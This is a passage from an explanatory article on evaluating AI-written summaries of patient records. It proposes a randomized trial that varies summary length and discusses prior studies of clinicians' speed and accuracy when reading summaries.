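The test also doesn't measure whether a summary saves the reader time. A model processes every word of a 412-word note, so extra words lower the note's score only if they make the model less accurate. Boll and colleagues also trained the models separately on each kind of summary, so the models could learn what its wording usually implied, whereas a doctor who receives a summary from an unfamiliar hospital has had no such training.

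Other tasks would cover some of these gaps. A hospital could check whether a model can use the summary to pick a safe antibiotic or name the test result that a GP needs to follow up. It would still find only the omissions that affect a task it had thought to include.

### Testing the people who read the record

A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to read a short, medium or long summary of a patient's record, or the record itself. The same system should write all the summaries, so that length is the main difference between them. Each doctor would review many patients and read all four kinds of text, but never see the same patient twice. They would have about as much time as they do at work.

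The doctors should use the summaries to make decisions rather than rate the text. For example, they might choose an antibiotic for a patient with a penicillin allergy, or decide whether a patient who has mentioned breathlessness can have knee surgery. Researchers would record how long each decision took, whether it was right, and whether the doctor missed a critical fact. For each missed fact, they should record whether the summary left it out or the doctor overlooked it. If short summaries fail mostly because of missing facts and long ones because of overlooked facts, the best length is the one where omissions and oversights together do the least harm.

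Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, came fairly close. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight heart failure patients. For some patients they had only the electronic record, and for others they also had an AI summary of it.

| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
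| Average time | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but all eight physicians said they would be likely to use the summaries, and seven said the summaries would save them time. Asking doctors about a summary therefore can't replace measuring how long they take when using it.

Physicians who took more of their answers from the summary finished faster, but they chose when to use it and may have relied on it more for easier patients. They answered about 83% of questions about heart procedures from the summary alone, but only 28% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. A discharge summary should state why a patient can't take a drug.

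Verma and colleagues didn't vary the length of the summaries, so their study can't show how long a summary should be. The physicians could also open the full record whenever the summary seemed incomplete, which a GP reading a hospital's letter often can't. The study was also small, with about 60 questionnaires. By a rough calculation, the summaries could have led physicians to answer one fewer question in 19 correctly, and the difference would have been indistinguishable from chance.

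Tests on other kinds of text suggest that the best length depends on the task. In *Multi-document Summarization by Graph Search and Matching* (1997), four people judged documents' relevance to a search faster when they read extracts a seventh as long as the originals, with no significant loss of accuracy. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) timed people as they classified articles, compared them and answered questions about them. Summaries helped more with overall judgments than with questions, which usually depend on a particular detail, as looking up an allergy does.

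Studies of clinicians' decisions have so far let length vary instead of controlling it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that clinicians made different treatment decisions when they read AI summaries of patient cases instead of the originals. The amount of shortening did not explain the change. Clinicians were somewhat less likely to recommend a follow-up visit when the summary was closer to the original in wording and meaning. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a summary's content and phrasing may matter more than its length.

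The main measure in Bedi and colleagues' small trial of software flags counted an omission as found if the software had flagged it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. A trial of length should avoid the equivalent, which would be crediting a long summary for containing an allergy that the doctor never noticed.

A proper trial would need to be much larger than these, but it would be feasible. Suppose doctors miss a critical fact in 10% of readings with one length and 5% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 430 readings of each version, or about 1,720 for all four. If 86 doctors each spent up to four minutes on each of 20 patients' records or summaries, the reading would take at most about 115 hours in total. The trial would need somewhat more readings than this, since readings by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

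Hospitals can recruit enough doctors for a trial comparing shorter and longer summaries. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day trial that randomly assigns 284 outpatient physicians either to receive AI chart summaries or to work as usual. The trial aims to reduce mental effort and doesn't compare summaries of different lengths, so it won't show whether shorter or longer ones lead to better decisions.
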